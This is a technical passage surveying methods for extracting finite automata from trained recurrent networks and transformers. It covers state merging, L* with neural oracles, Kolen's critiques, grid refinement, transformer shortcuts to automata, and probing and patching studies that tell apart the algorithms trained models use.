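Merrill and Tsilivis start with one state for every prefix of the sample strings and then merge states. If the sample strings are "abba" and "b", the prefixes are the empty string, a, ab, abb, abba and b. A network that perfectly recognizes strings with an even number of a's accepts the empty string, abba and b and rejects the other three. Before merging, the six states form a prefix tree, joined by the symbols that lead from one prefix to the next. The tree classifies these six strings as the network does, but it has no path for "abab" or any other string that isn't one of them.

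The algorithm then merges two states $i$ and $j$ if the network gives both the same verdict and their activations satisfy

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) > 1 - \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is a tolerance that the researcher sets. If the activations for the three accepted prefixes are nearly parallel, and likewise for the three rejected ones, two states remain. The path from the empty string to b becomes a loop on Even, the path from a to ab becomes a loop on Odd, and the two remaining kinds of step lead from Even to Odd and back. The automaton now gives a verdict on every string of a's and b's, although the sample contained only two.

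The condition on the activations is necessary because prefixes with the same verdict can belong to different states. In the account example, this is true of a prefix with no wrong passwords and a prefix with one. Only the activations can stop the algorithm from merging such prefixes. Merging can also leave a state with two transitions on the same symbol, which makes the automaton nondeterministic. A standard construction turns it back into a DFA, and minimisation then removes the redundant states.

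The tolerance matters a great deal. For the repetitions of "ab", a tolerance of 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.4 it was nearly minimal. A very strict tolerance produced a correct but highly redundant automaton, which minimisation reduced to the right two states. In their main experiments Merrill and Tsilivis set $\kappa = 0.01$, and theory offers some support for a value this low. The units of their networks output numbers between −1 and 1, and large weights push these outputs towards the two extremes. If every unit were exactly at an extreme, the network would have finitely many activations and would be a finite automaton. Two such activations with 100 entries have a cosine of 0.98 if they differ in one entry, so a threshold of 0.99 merges only identical ones. For networks that are merely close to the extremes, the merger is safe if

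$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \epsilon\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between an activation and its extreme version, with both scaled to length one. For $d = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, this allows an $\epsilon$ of just under 0.03.

With 300 sample strings of ten symbols, the method recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in every run. It recovered the seventh in three of five runs, with an average fidelity of 99.6 per cent. Merrill and Tsilivis also compared one network after 2 and after 20 passes through its training data. The network was already perfectly accurate after 2 passes, but extraction needed far fewer strings after 20 because the activations had become easier to sort into states. They tentatively suggest that continued training draws together the activations that belong to the same state.

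In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output the parity of the 1s in a binary string, using every string of up to ten symbols. They extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. Two prefixes shared a state only if they led to the same activation, which is a stricter criterion than a similarity threshold. Early in training, the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate branch for each training string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton became finite, the network was correct on much longer strings, tested up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of activations that merged came from prefixes whose correct outputs agree after every continuation.

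Their theory of the process also predicts redundant states. The network starts with small weights, so each step shrinks the distance between activations, and long prefixes end up closer together than short ones. Long prefixes merge first and some short ones may never merge, so the finished network can compute parity correctly with more than the two states required.

### Learning an automaton from queries

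L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, looks for continuations that distinguish one prefix from another. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that L\* builds up the Myhill-Nerode equivalence of the target language step by step, using two kinds of query. In a membership query, L\* submits a string and learns whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, L\* submits an automaton and receives either confirmation that it recognizes the language or a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

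L\* keeps the verdicts in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state until a new column separates them. For the even-a's language the run is short. The only column at first is the empty continuation, so each row contains just the verdict on the prefix itself:

- The empty string gives accept, and its row becomes the start state.
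- The string a gives reject. No state has this row yet, so it becomes a second state. The string b gives accept, the same row as the start state.
- The two extensions of a are aa, which gives accept, and ab, which gives reject. Both rows match existing states.

The table is now closed, because one more symbol from either state always leads to a row that already belongs to a state. The table also gives the transitions: a switches between the two states, and b leaves the state unchanged. L\* has built the minimal automaton with five membership queries, and an equivalence query then tests it. If the network is perfect, the query finds no counterexample and the run ends. If the network wrongly rejected "bbbb", an exact equivalence query would return a counterexample and L\* would have to add states to account for the error.

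The account that locks for good after three wrong passwords in a row needs counterexamples even if the network is perfect. Write w for a wrong password and r for a right one. The empty string, w and r all leave the account open, so L\* first proposes a single state that is always open. The counterexample www refutes it. In the version that Weiss and colleagues print, L\* takes a suffix of each counterexample as a new column. Once it has the columns w and ww, all four states have different rows:

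| Prefix | No continuation | Then w | Then ww |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | open | open | open |
| w | open | open | locked |
| ww | open | locked | locked |
| www | locked | locked | locked |

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) states Angluin's result that, if the answers are always correct, L\* is guaranteed to return the minimal DFA in time polynomial in the size of that DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

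Weiss and colleagues used a trained recurrent network to answer the queries. Membership queries are easy, since the network classifies any string. Equivalence queries are hard, because nobody can check every string and random strings may take a long time to expose a small difference. So Weiss and colleagues compare L\*'s proposal with a second, rougher automaton, which they build from a partition of the activations in the same way as Omlin and Giles. The partition starts as a single region that contains everything. The algorithm explores both automata in parallel from their start states, and it stops when it meets one of two conflicts:

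- The network and L\*'s automaton give different verdicts on a string. This string is a counterexample.
- Two prefixes reach the same region but different states of L\*'s automaton. That automaton is minimal, so some continuation separates the two states. The algorithm adds this continuation to both prefixes and runs the two strings through the network. If the network contradicts L\*'s automaton on either string, the algorithm has found a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two.

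The extraction ends when exploration finds no more conflicts or time runs out. Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified the string. Ending without a conflict is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the two automata agree with each other. In one run, the method ended with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. To make this less likely, the first split divides the space along several dimensions at once.

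The method returned the correct automaton for the Tomita languages in under two seconds each time. Weiss and colleagues also trained nine networks of one type on random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet. All but one of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. Fidelity on strings of 1,000 symbols averaged 99.9 per cent across the extracted automata.

Their harder tests used balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Each counterexample typically extended the automaton by one level of nesting, up to depth 8. Fidelity on the training strings was 99.98 per cent for both networks tested. With random strings in place of the search through the activations, fidelity was 87.12 per cent for one network and 94.19 per cent for the other, and the automata handled only two or three levels of nesting. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network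 accepted, despite its perfect score on about 44,600 training strings.

Extraction failed for a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, but it still exposed an error in the network. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet within seconds the queries showed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The automaton then grew to 134 states before time ran out, and it did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could describe this network.

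Random sampling has one advantage over their search, since it comes with a guarantee and needs no access to activations. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use it to extract grammars for nested structures such as brackets, which are more powerful than finite automata. Before accepting its $i$-th proposal, their algorithm tests it on

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

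random examples. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 369 examples for the first proposal and 993 for the tenth. The chance of ever accepting a proposal that disagrees with the network on more than 1 per cent of examples is then at most 5 per cent. The 1 per cent refers only to the distribution that the examples come from. On random strings of 20 brackets and with $\epsilon = 0.02$, the automaton that rejects everything would count as an acceptable description of a perfect bracket checker.

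### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no single vector that carries forward information about earlier symbols, so it is unclear which activations to partition. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-type transformers to classify strings and took the last layer's vector at a special marker at the start of each string. They then trained a recurrent network to reproduce both this vector and the transformer's classifications, and applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. The table gives some of their results as percentages. For each language, about half of the test strings belong to it, so guessing gives about 50%.

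| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Copy agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 (no "000") | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Balanced brackets, depth up to 4 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Tomita 6 (numbers of 0s and 1s equal modulo 3) | 50.2 | 52.9 | 76.0 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Parity | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |

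Where the transformer had learned the language, the automaton matched it almost perfectly. The parity row is strange because the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6 per cent of strings, although it was extracted from a copy that agreed with the transformer only half the time. If all three rates refer to the same strings, the automaton agreed with the copy only about half the time. A transformer that classified nearly every string the same way would have an accuracy near 50 per cent and would be easy for a trivial automaton to match, but this doesn't explain why the copy agreed with the transformer so much less often than the automaton did. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this discrepancy.

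For languages that the transformers learned poorly, the extracted automata had around 30 states, while the correct ones typically have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the transformers had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. They might be right, but L\* also returns a large automaton for any network that makes scattered errors, because each counterexample can add states.

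Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that the recurrent copy is unnecessary and that a partition of the copy's activations describes the copy, not the transformer. They instead partitioned the transformer's own activations, taken just before the output layer. The transformer does not compute each of these activations from the previous one, so they treat its whole computation on a prefix as the counterpart of running the automaton on that prefix from its start state. They also adapted L\* to extract Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states can carry any label, not just accept or reject. This lets them study transformers that predict the state itself or the symbols that may come next.

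They trained one-layer transformers to predict states on 32-symbol strings and tested them on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. For five of the seven languages, accuracy was at least 95 per cent and extraction returned the target automaton in all three runs. They conclude that the method recovers the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language.

Their results on parity show that extraction can return a correct automaton from a transformer that doesn't track state reliably. Accuracy at the last ten positions was 45.8 per cent, so none of the transformers could have been tracking parity reliably at that length. Yet extraction returned the correct two-state automaton in two of the three runs. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and an equivalence check that explores short strings first can finish before it reaches such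 a mistake. On the long strings, the extracted automata had a fidelity of only 49.6 per cent. A correct automaton is therefore weak evidence about a transformer until someone has measured fidelity on strings much longer than those the search explored.

The choice of training data can also leave a state out of the extracted automaton. Many automata have what Adriaensen and Maene call a garbage state, a rejecting state that the automaton cannot leave once it enters. In the language of strings that contain only 1s, a single 0 leads to this state. Training only on accepted strings therefore leaves out every string with a 0. After such training, the transformers for this language had zero accuracy on the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted automaton had no garbage state and matched the transformers' predictions with 100 per cent fidelity. The missing state showed which part of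 the language the transformers had failed to learn.

Sequence accuracy, a common measure of success, can fail to detect the same gap. The model predicts at each position which symbols may come next and whether the string may end. The measure counts a string as accepted if the model allowed every symbol in it and allowed it to end where it does. Suppose a bracket model correctly forbids a closing bracket when none is open but, if one appears anyway, continues as if the string were still valid. The measure rejects the string at that bracket, so later predictions don't affect the score. The model can therefore get a perfect score without representing that the string can no longer become valid. Adriaensen and Maene infer from this that a model can score perfectly and still have learned the wrong language.

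### Outputs and activations support different claims

An automaton built only from a network's outputs can support only claims about the network's behaviour. This applies to da Silva and Yovine's method and, less obviously, to that of Weiss and colleagues. Their algorithm reads activations to find counterexamples, but it returns L\*'s automaton, whose states are rows of verdicts. For the network that counts a's modulo four, L\* would propose just Even and Odd, and the partition would only need to be fine enough to avoid conflicts with those two states.

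Adriaensen and Maene write that the partition aligns the automaton's states with regions of the activation space. The search checks that no region mixes two of L\*'s states, but only for the activations it visits. Weiss and colleagues could have returned the automaton built from the partition instead, but they report that it was often less accurate than L\*'s.

Clustering and state merging tie each state to a set of activations. Any new activation can be assigned to the nearest cluster, so the clusters act as a decoder. This lets a researcher test on new strings whether the state is decodable and whether transition preservation holds. Minimisation discards some of this evidence. The two-unit network with four boxes keeps both the latest symbol and the parity, but its minimised automaton omits the latest symbol. Minimisation would also remove the redundant states that van Rossem and Saxe found.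 Claims about what happens inside the network should therefore rest on the automaton before minimisation. Neither version establishes that the outputs depend on the states, and the regions may be a product of the extraction method rather than part of the network's computation.

### How far extraction does without a hypothesis

Although nobody has to name a state beforehand, the researcher still makes at least six decisions that limit what the automaton can look like.

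L\* takes the alphabet as an input, and every state needs a transition for every symbol. With ten states, ten columns and two symbols, its observation table has at most 300 entries. With 100,000 tokens, a realistic vocabulary for a language model, it has at most about ten million. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural surrogate partly because automata learning works poorly with large sets of observations and actions. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposes an algorithm for very large or even infinite alphabets. A researcher can also group the tokens into a few classes, but the grouping is a hypothesis about which differences between tokens matter.

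The method also assumes that finitely many states are enough. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets of unlimited depth, so Weiss and colleagues obtained a series of automata for increasing depths. Each was a good approximation, but none represented a counter that goes up and down. Merrill and Tsilivis warn that a finite automaton may only approximate the more complex behaviour of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that can count.

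A wider class of machines doesn't remove the difficulty. Da Silva and Yovine examine an earlier method for extracting bracket grammars. It recorded "reject" for every unbalanced string without testing the network on it, because no grammar of the assumed kind could accept one. For one transformer trained on brackets, this produced an automaton with 2 states. When da Silva and Yovine tested the same transformer on the unbalanced strings, it accepted some of them, errors that the assumption had hidden, and the automaton grew to 53 states.

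The third decision is to make the automaton deterministic. Clustering can impose this by majority vote, even when activations in the same cluster lead to different clusters on the same input symbol.

The researcher also chooses which of the network's outputs the automaton should reproduce. An automaton for the network's final verdict can have fewer states than one for its predictions of the next symbol, because different predictions may lead to the same verdict. If the network outputs probabilities, the researcher must also set the threshold between accept and reject.

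The experimenter must also choose the number or width of the regions by setting the grid's $q$, the number of clusters or the tolerance $\kappa$. Abdullah X's experiments used four clusters for processes that had four hidden states, but nobody knows the number of hidden states in an unfamiliar model. The number of memory states is also a parameter of the extraction in *Finite-State Controllers*. The method of Weiss and colleagues avoids a fixed number but still needs a time limit and a depth for the first split.

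The last decision is which strings to sample. If no sampled string uses a transition, that transition is either missing from the automaton or a guess. Strings of ten symbols cannot show what a network does after fifty symbols, and strings from the training distribution may never reach a garbage state.

The states of a finished automaton still need names, and for a language model, naming them takes a separate analysis. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) recorded activations from a middle layer of the language model GPT-OSS-20B while the model solved mathematics problems. It learned a compressed version of the activations, clustered it, and interpreted each cluster from the stretches of text that fell into it. It used separate parts of the data to form the clusters, name them, and evaluate the resulting state machine.

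The paper reports that clustering the raw activations of the same layer did not give comparably interpretable sequences of states, so the states available to name depended on what was clustered. The paper's summary score compares two descriptions of the model's reasoning, one that a language model writes from the full text and one that another model writes from the sequence of states alone. A high score means that the named states match what a reader can see in the text, but not that they reflect how GPT-OSS-20B computes its answers.

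## Why an extracted automaton may not describe the model's computation

An extracted automaton can agree with a network on every test string and still misdescribe how the network works. Its states may result only from how a researcher divided up the activations. Or they may describe the behaviour correctly, while the network produces the same outputs without stepping from one state to the next. Researchers raised the first problem with small recurrent networks soon after extraction began, and the second matters most for transformers.

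### Activations that drift apart

Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extraction can return a finite machine from a network that is not one. The argument has three premises:

1. Two activations belong to the same state only if the network gives the same outputs after both of them, for every possible future input.
2. Extraction from activations treats all the activations in a region as one state.
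3. In some recurrent networks, activations that start close together move apart exponentially fast, although all of them stay within a bounded part of the space.

In such a network, two activations from the same region will eventually give different outputs on the same input, however small the region. The region is therefore not a state, and an automaton built from it describes the network incorrectly. Premise 1 is the Myhill-Nerode equivalence, applied to activations instead of prefixes. Premise 3 describes sensitivity to initial conditions, one of the usual criteria for chaos.

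One of Kolen's illustrations is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result, so 0.8 becomes 0.6. The output is A if the number is below one third, B if it is in the middle third and C if it is above two thirds. Starting from 0.1, the rule gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, with outputs AABCBABCB. Starting from 0.101, it gives 0.856 as the ninth number, and the outputs are AABCBABCC. The gap between the numbers in the two sequences doubles at every step, so starting a thousand times closer would delay the disagreement by only about ten steps.

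If a researcher treats the three intervals as states, A sometimes leads to A (0.1 becomes 0.2) and sometimes to B (0.2 becomes 0.4). B leads to C or A, and C leads to B or C. The extracted machine looks random even though the rule is deterministic. Taking a majority vote among the activations in each region would delete half the transitions and so hide the problem.

Kolen also ran a recurrent network with three units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is negative and B otherwise. The run started from a thousand activations inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step all gave B, and after ten steps all gave A. By step 17 they were spreading along a two-dimensional sheet, and some gave A while others gave B. By step 50 they had spread as far as the network's dynamics allow. Someone who looked only at steps one and ten would have had good reason to call the ball a single state.

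The argument depends on premise 3. The three-unit network shows that such divergence is possible, but Kolen does not report training it to recognise a language, so the example does not show how often trained networks behave this way. Divergence is also hard to diagnose because, according to Kolen, it is probably intractable to tell a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

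### What the observer contributes

Kolen's other argument in *Fool's Gold* concerns dividing the space. A point moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the point is right of a vertical line and l if it is left. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. If the observer collects these sequences from many points with different speeds, the number of l's in the resulting language depends on the number of r's before them, with no upper limit, so no finite automaton can recognise it. It needs a context-free grammar, the next level up in the usual hierarchy of formal languages.

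Now the observer divides the circle into three regions and writes r, c or l, while the points move exactly as before. Each turn gives three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. No context-free grammar can generate that language, which belongs to the next class up, the context-sensitive languages. Kolen concludes that the complexity class is an artefact of the observation, and that the researcher's bias makes a network equivalent to a finite automaton.

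This conclusion goes further than the example supports. With two regions, a point with a fixed speed produces at most three different sequences per turn, and with three regions, at most seven. The high complexity appears only when the observer pools points of all speeds. A trained classifier's output layer also divides its activations into those it accepts and those it rejects, and no observer chose that division. The argument is stronger against a grid or a set of clusters, because the researcher chooses those boundaries.

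Kolen concedes that a network's actual dynamics may not matter to an engineer who trains it only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. The objection applies to people who want to understand the network.

### Clusters in untrained networks

Even when activations form clear clusters, training may not have produced those clusters. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, tested this on the Reber grammar, a small finite machine that generates strings of letters. A diagram from 1988 had already shown an untrained network's activations clustering by the latest letter, but Cleeremans and colleagues (1989) presented the clustering as a product of training.

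Kolen ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through an untrained two-unit network with random weights. The activations clustered by the last two letters of the string. In the Reber grammar, those two letters determine the state, so the clusters corresponded to the states of a grammar the network had never learned.

The explanation is that recurrent networks with random weights are normally contractive, meaning that each input symbol squeezes the whole space of activations into a smaller region. Suppose a network with a single unit replaces its activation $h$ with $h/4$ after an a, and with $h/4 + 3/4$ after a b. If the activation starts between 0 and 1, it is at most 1/4 after an a and at least 3/4 after a b. After "aa" it lies between 0 and 1/16, and after "ba" between 3/16 and 1/4. The latest symbol determines the region, the symbol before it determines a smaller region inside that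 one, and so on backwards, with each symbol having a quarter of the effect of the one that follows it.

Because the regions exist before training, Kolen points out, it is always possible to build an output function for a random network that labels them with the correct states. On this account, much of what training adds is the labelling. Tiňo and colleagues called this effect "Markovian architectural bias" in papers from 2004 and 2007, which *Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) cites. "Markovian" refers to dependence on recent symbols, and "architectural" means that the bias is present before any learning.

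The effect can be controlled for because it yields only states that the last few symbols determine. The prefixes "ab" and "aab" end in the same two letters but contain one and two a's, so a strongly contracting network puts them close together and mixes Even with Odd. Clusters that match the parity of a long string are therefore much better evidence of learning than clusters that match the Reber states. For any language, a researcher can build an automaton whose states are the last one, two or three symbols, and see how much the extracted automaton improves on it. The untrained-model control serves the same purpose. The near tie between trained and untrained transformers in Abdullah X's experiments suggests that this control matters outside recurrent networks too.

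### Refining the partition until it stops growing

When coarse regions mislead, finer ones may help. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) cite Casey's result that if a network robustly models a finite automaton, the grid method of Giles and colleagues will recover that automaton at a fine enough resolution. Blair and Pollack used this idea to test whether a network's language is regular, meaning that some finite automaton recognises it exactly.

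They start from the network's own verdicts, so the first division has just two regions, the activations that the output unit accepts and those it rejects. They then refine it step by step:

- Split a region whenever two activations in it move to different regions on the same symbol.
- After each round, draw an automaton with one state per region and an arrow for every move that occurs between regions. This automaton may be nondeterministic.
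- Stop if it becomes deterministic.

If the procedure stops, the automaton models the network exactly. A string takes the network through a series of activations, each in some region. When each region has only one transition per symbol, the automaton passes through the same regions in the same order, and the last region lies wholly on one side of the accept boundary, so both accept the string or both reject it. If the language is not regular, the automata keep growing forever.

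This answers much of Kolen's argument about the observer, because the researcher decides only how finely to compute. The procedure separates two activations only if some continuation leads the network to different classifications, so the finished regions satisfy premise 1 by construction.

An exact computation is impossible in practice, so Blair and Pollack approximated the space with a grid of 200 by 200 points, then one of 500 by 500. The refinement always ends on a finite grid, but the number of states it produces should level off as the grid gets finer if the language is regular, and rise sharply if it is not. They applied this method to networks with two units and 17 parameters, trained on Tomita's seven original data sets. The table gives the number of states.

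| Training set | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Tomita 4, data just learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Tomita 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Tomita 6, data just learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Tomita 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

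Five of the seven networks had apparently learned a language that no finite automaton recognises, even though they classified all their training strings correctly. With more training, two of these languages became regular, but the other three were still non-regular after 10,000 passes through the data. Extraction with a coarse enough grid would have produced a small finite automaton for each of them.

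The fourth network's largest automaton at the finer resolution had 2,564 states after 371 passes and four after 372, though the weights had moved by a distance of only 0.004. The difference would not have shown up on the training data, because the network already classified all of it correctly.

The fifth network's activations look like scattered points with no clusters, yet refinement produced a seven-state automaton. Clusters can also appear without learning, as in Kolen's random network, so a plot of the activations is weak evidence for or against the presence of a finite machine.

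Unfinished automata can still support definite claims about a network. The second network was meant to learn repetitions of "10", and the refinement of its automata never settled. But Blair and Pollack still inferred from the early, nondeterministic automata that the network rejects every string ending in 1, accepts every non-empty repetition of "10", and rejects every string ending in 110.

Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong empirical evidence, not proof, and do not claim that the method scales. The finer grid has 250,000 points with two units and would have about $10^{27}$ with ten. Their training sets were also tiny, with only 16 strings for the first language, and they suggest that more comprehensive data might keep networks from learning non-regular solutions. This is consistent with van Rossem and Saxe's findings, who trained a network on every string of up to ten symbols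 and observed that its activations merged.

### Noise, fidelity and longer strings

Training can also remove the divergence that premise 3 describes. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), recurrent networks trained with noise in their units have activations that form compact clusters. From any point in a cluster, a given symbol always takes the network to the same next cluster. The paper concludes that the states are not a result of artificially dividing the space. This stability makes sense, because a network that amplified small differences would also amplify the noise and give worse answers. The check is easy to repeat by starting a network from many points in a region, feeding in a symbol, and seeing whether the resulting points stay together.

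When the space is too large to divide finely, researchers rely on held-out fidelity instead, and the length of the test strings matters a great deal. In the doubling rule, the two starting points agreed for eight outputs and differed on the ninth, so a test that stopped after eight would have missed the difference. Weiss and colleagues measured an average fidelity of 99.9 per cent on strings of 1,000 symbols, which is much stronger evidence that small differences do not build up, at least along the strings they sampled. Most of the parity automata that Adriaensen and Maene extracted were correct, but on long strings the automata matched their transformers only about half the time.

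High fidelity on long strings answers the charge that the automaton is illusory, but only as a description of behaviour.

### The same automaton without the steps

The other main argument accepts the automaton as a correct description of the outputs and asks what follows about the network:

1. An automaton fixes which output belongs to every string.
2. Several different procedures can compute those outputs, and some of them never produce the automaton's states in order.
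3. Fidelity, and any extraction that uses only outputs, depends on the outputs alone.

Perfect fidelity therefore cannot show which of these procedures the network carries out. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can implement alternative procedures for every finite automaton.

The key idea is to compose transitions instead of following states. Take the account that locks for good after three wrong passwords in a row, with states 0, 1 and 2 for the current run of wrong passwords and L for locked. Each symbol is a function that gives a next state for every current state, and so is each stretch of symbols:

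| Stretch | From 0 | From 1 | From 2 | From L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 2 | L | L |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 | L |
| w then w | 2 | L | L | L |
| r then w | 1 | 1 | 1 | L |

A model can process the log w, w, r, w by working out the function for the first two attempts and the function for the last two at the same time, then joining them. "w then w" takes 0 to 2 and "r then w" takes 2 to 1, so the account ends with one wrong password. The model does not have to compute the state after the first attempt or the third. Joining neighbouring stretches in pairs covers 100 symbols in seven rounds, because $2^7 = 128$. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for any finite automaton, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the string's length and a width that grows at most with the square of the number of states.

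Many automata allow even shallower solutions. For parity, one layer is enough, because attention can add up the a's at all positions at once and the rest of the layer can work out whether the total is even. For a walker on a line of $n$ squares with a wall at each end, two layers are enough if the model can find the last time the walker stood at a wall. Moves into a wall have no effect, but every move after that time changes the walker's position, so the model can find the current position by starting at that wall and adding the steps right minus the steps left.

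Krohn and Rhodes proved that a large class of automata can be broken down into modular counters and resettable memories, and a transformer can simulate each part in one layer. Automata outside this class include those that track every rearrangement of five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot simulate these on inputs of every length unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal.

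Trained transformers find shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new strings. A transformer that followed the states one by one would need a layer for each transition, so models with at most 16 layers cannot have processed the strings that way. Nor can they have memorised the answers, since training covered at most a million strings. In models trained on the walker task, some attention heads picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as the two-layer construction requires. But Liu and colleagues do not claim that trained models match their proofs in general, and they could interpret only a few simple models.

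The parity models' errors suggest that these models add up the ones and have learned separately for each total whether it is even. Training strings contained 0s and 1s with equal probability, so a string of 100 symbols almost always had between 35 and 65 ones. The models' accuracy depended on the number of ones in the string and fell as the proportion of ones moved away from a half, whereas an LSTM made no such errors.

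The running total may be the model's real intermediate variable, although it isn't a state of the two-state automaton. In that case, the automaton describes the model well on ordinary strings but predicts its output wrongly on strings with unusual totals. Liu and colleagues also guided transformers towards the step-by-step solution by having them write out intermediate results and attend mostly to recent ones. Those models kept perfect accuracy on unusual and longer strings, so the same automaton can correspond to different computations with different limits.

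### Telling the procedures apart

Li and colleagues worked out how to distinguish such procedures by examining a model's internals. They fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 language models on sequences of 100 reshuffles of three or five objects, training them to predict the current order of the objects after each reshuffle. With three objects, the automaton has six states, one for each order.

Every reshuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of two-object swaps. The parity of the current order is therefore the parity of the number of odd reshuffles so far, and computing it is the same problem as checking whether a string has an even number of a's. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, and a transformer can compute it in a few layers.

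The study covers four algorithms. The sequential algorithm applies one reshuffle per layer, from left to right. The parallel algorithm uses a fixed number of layers whatever the length of the sequence, and it works for three objects but probably not for five. The associative algorithm merges neighbouring stretches of the sequence, as in the account example. The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity of the order in a few early layers and finds the rest by merging.

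To tell them apart, Li and colleagues used linear probes at each layer, one for the state and one for its parity, together with an intervention called prefix patching. They take a clean sequence and a corrupted copy that differs only in the first reshuffle, so that the final orders differ. The model reads the corrupted copy, but at one chosen layer they replace the activations at all positions up to $t$ with those from the clean run. They then measure how far the answer moves back:

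$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(\text{patched}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})}{\mathrm{LD}(\text{clean}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{corrupted})}$$

LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean answer, and 0 means it has no effect. The method shows how far along the sequence information about the first reshuffle has travelled by a given layer.

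Consider the associative algorithm on eight reshuffles. After layer 1, position 2 holds the combined effect of reshuffles 1 and 2. After layer 2, position 4 holds the effect of the first four. In layer 3 the last position combines that with the effect of the last four and has the answer. A patch at layer 1 must therefore reach position 2 to have any effect, and a patch at layer 2 must reach position 4. The necessary prefix doubles with each layer. The other algorithms leave different traces:

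| Algorithm | State probe | Parity probe | Prefix patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Correct for one more position per layer | Same, or stays at chance | Necessary prefix grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Works up to a certain layer, then has no effect |
| Associative | Correct for twice as many positions per layer | Same, or stays at chance | Necessary prefix doubles per layer |
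| Parity-associative | Correct for twice as many positions per layer | Perfect after a few layers | Doubling, plus a zone where the patch restores everything except parity |

The zone in the parity-associative pattern arises because parity reaches the last position in earlier layers than the other information does. In the middle layers, the last position already holds the parity of the corrupted sequence, but patching the earlier positions can still correct the other information. The model therefore favors orders that have the wrong parity but are otherwise right.

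Li and colleagues found that the trained models consistently showed traces of either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, with no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. Probing and patching always agreed on whether a model was associative, and the patching results varied little across 200 pairs of input sequences. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different algorithms.

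Extraction from outputs could not distinguish these models. For three objects, L\* would return the same machine for both types, with six states and six transitions from each state. Fidelity would be nearly perfect for both, up to about the training length. Clustering the activations just before the output layer would probably not help either, because any model that gets the six orders right must keep them distinct there. The models differ in their earlier layers, which the automaton does not represent.

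Probes can distinguish parity-associative models from associative ones, but only because someone thought to look for parity. At around the second layer of the parity-associative models for three objects, the state probe gives the correct order a probability of about one third. Three orders share each parity, so at that depth the model represents only the parity. But in some associative models, parity is not linearly decodable at any layer, even though the state determines the parity and is decodable at the last layer. This is possible because a linear probe can pick out each of the six groups of activations even when no flat boundary separates the three even orders from the three odd ones.

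The two types behave differently on sequences longer than those in training. Associative models begin to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length. Parity-associative models still get the parity right after they begin to get the order wrong, and they tend to generalise less well overall. An extraction that covered these long sequences would have to add states for the errors, and the larger automaton would not show that parity was computed separately.

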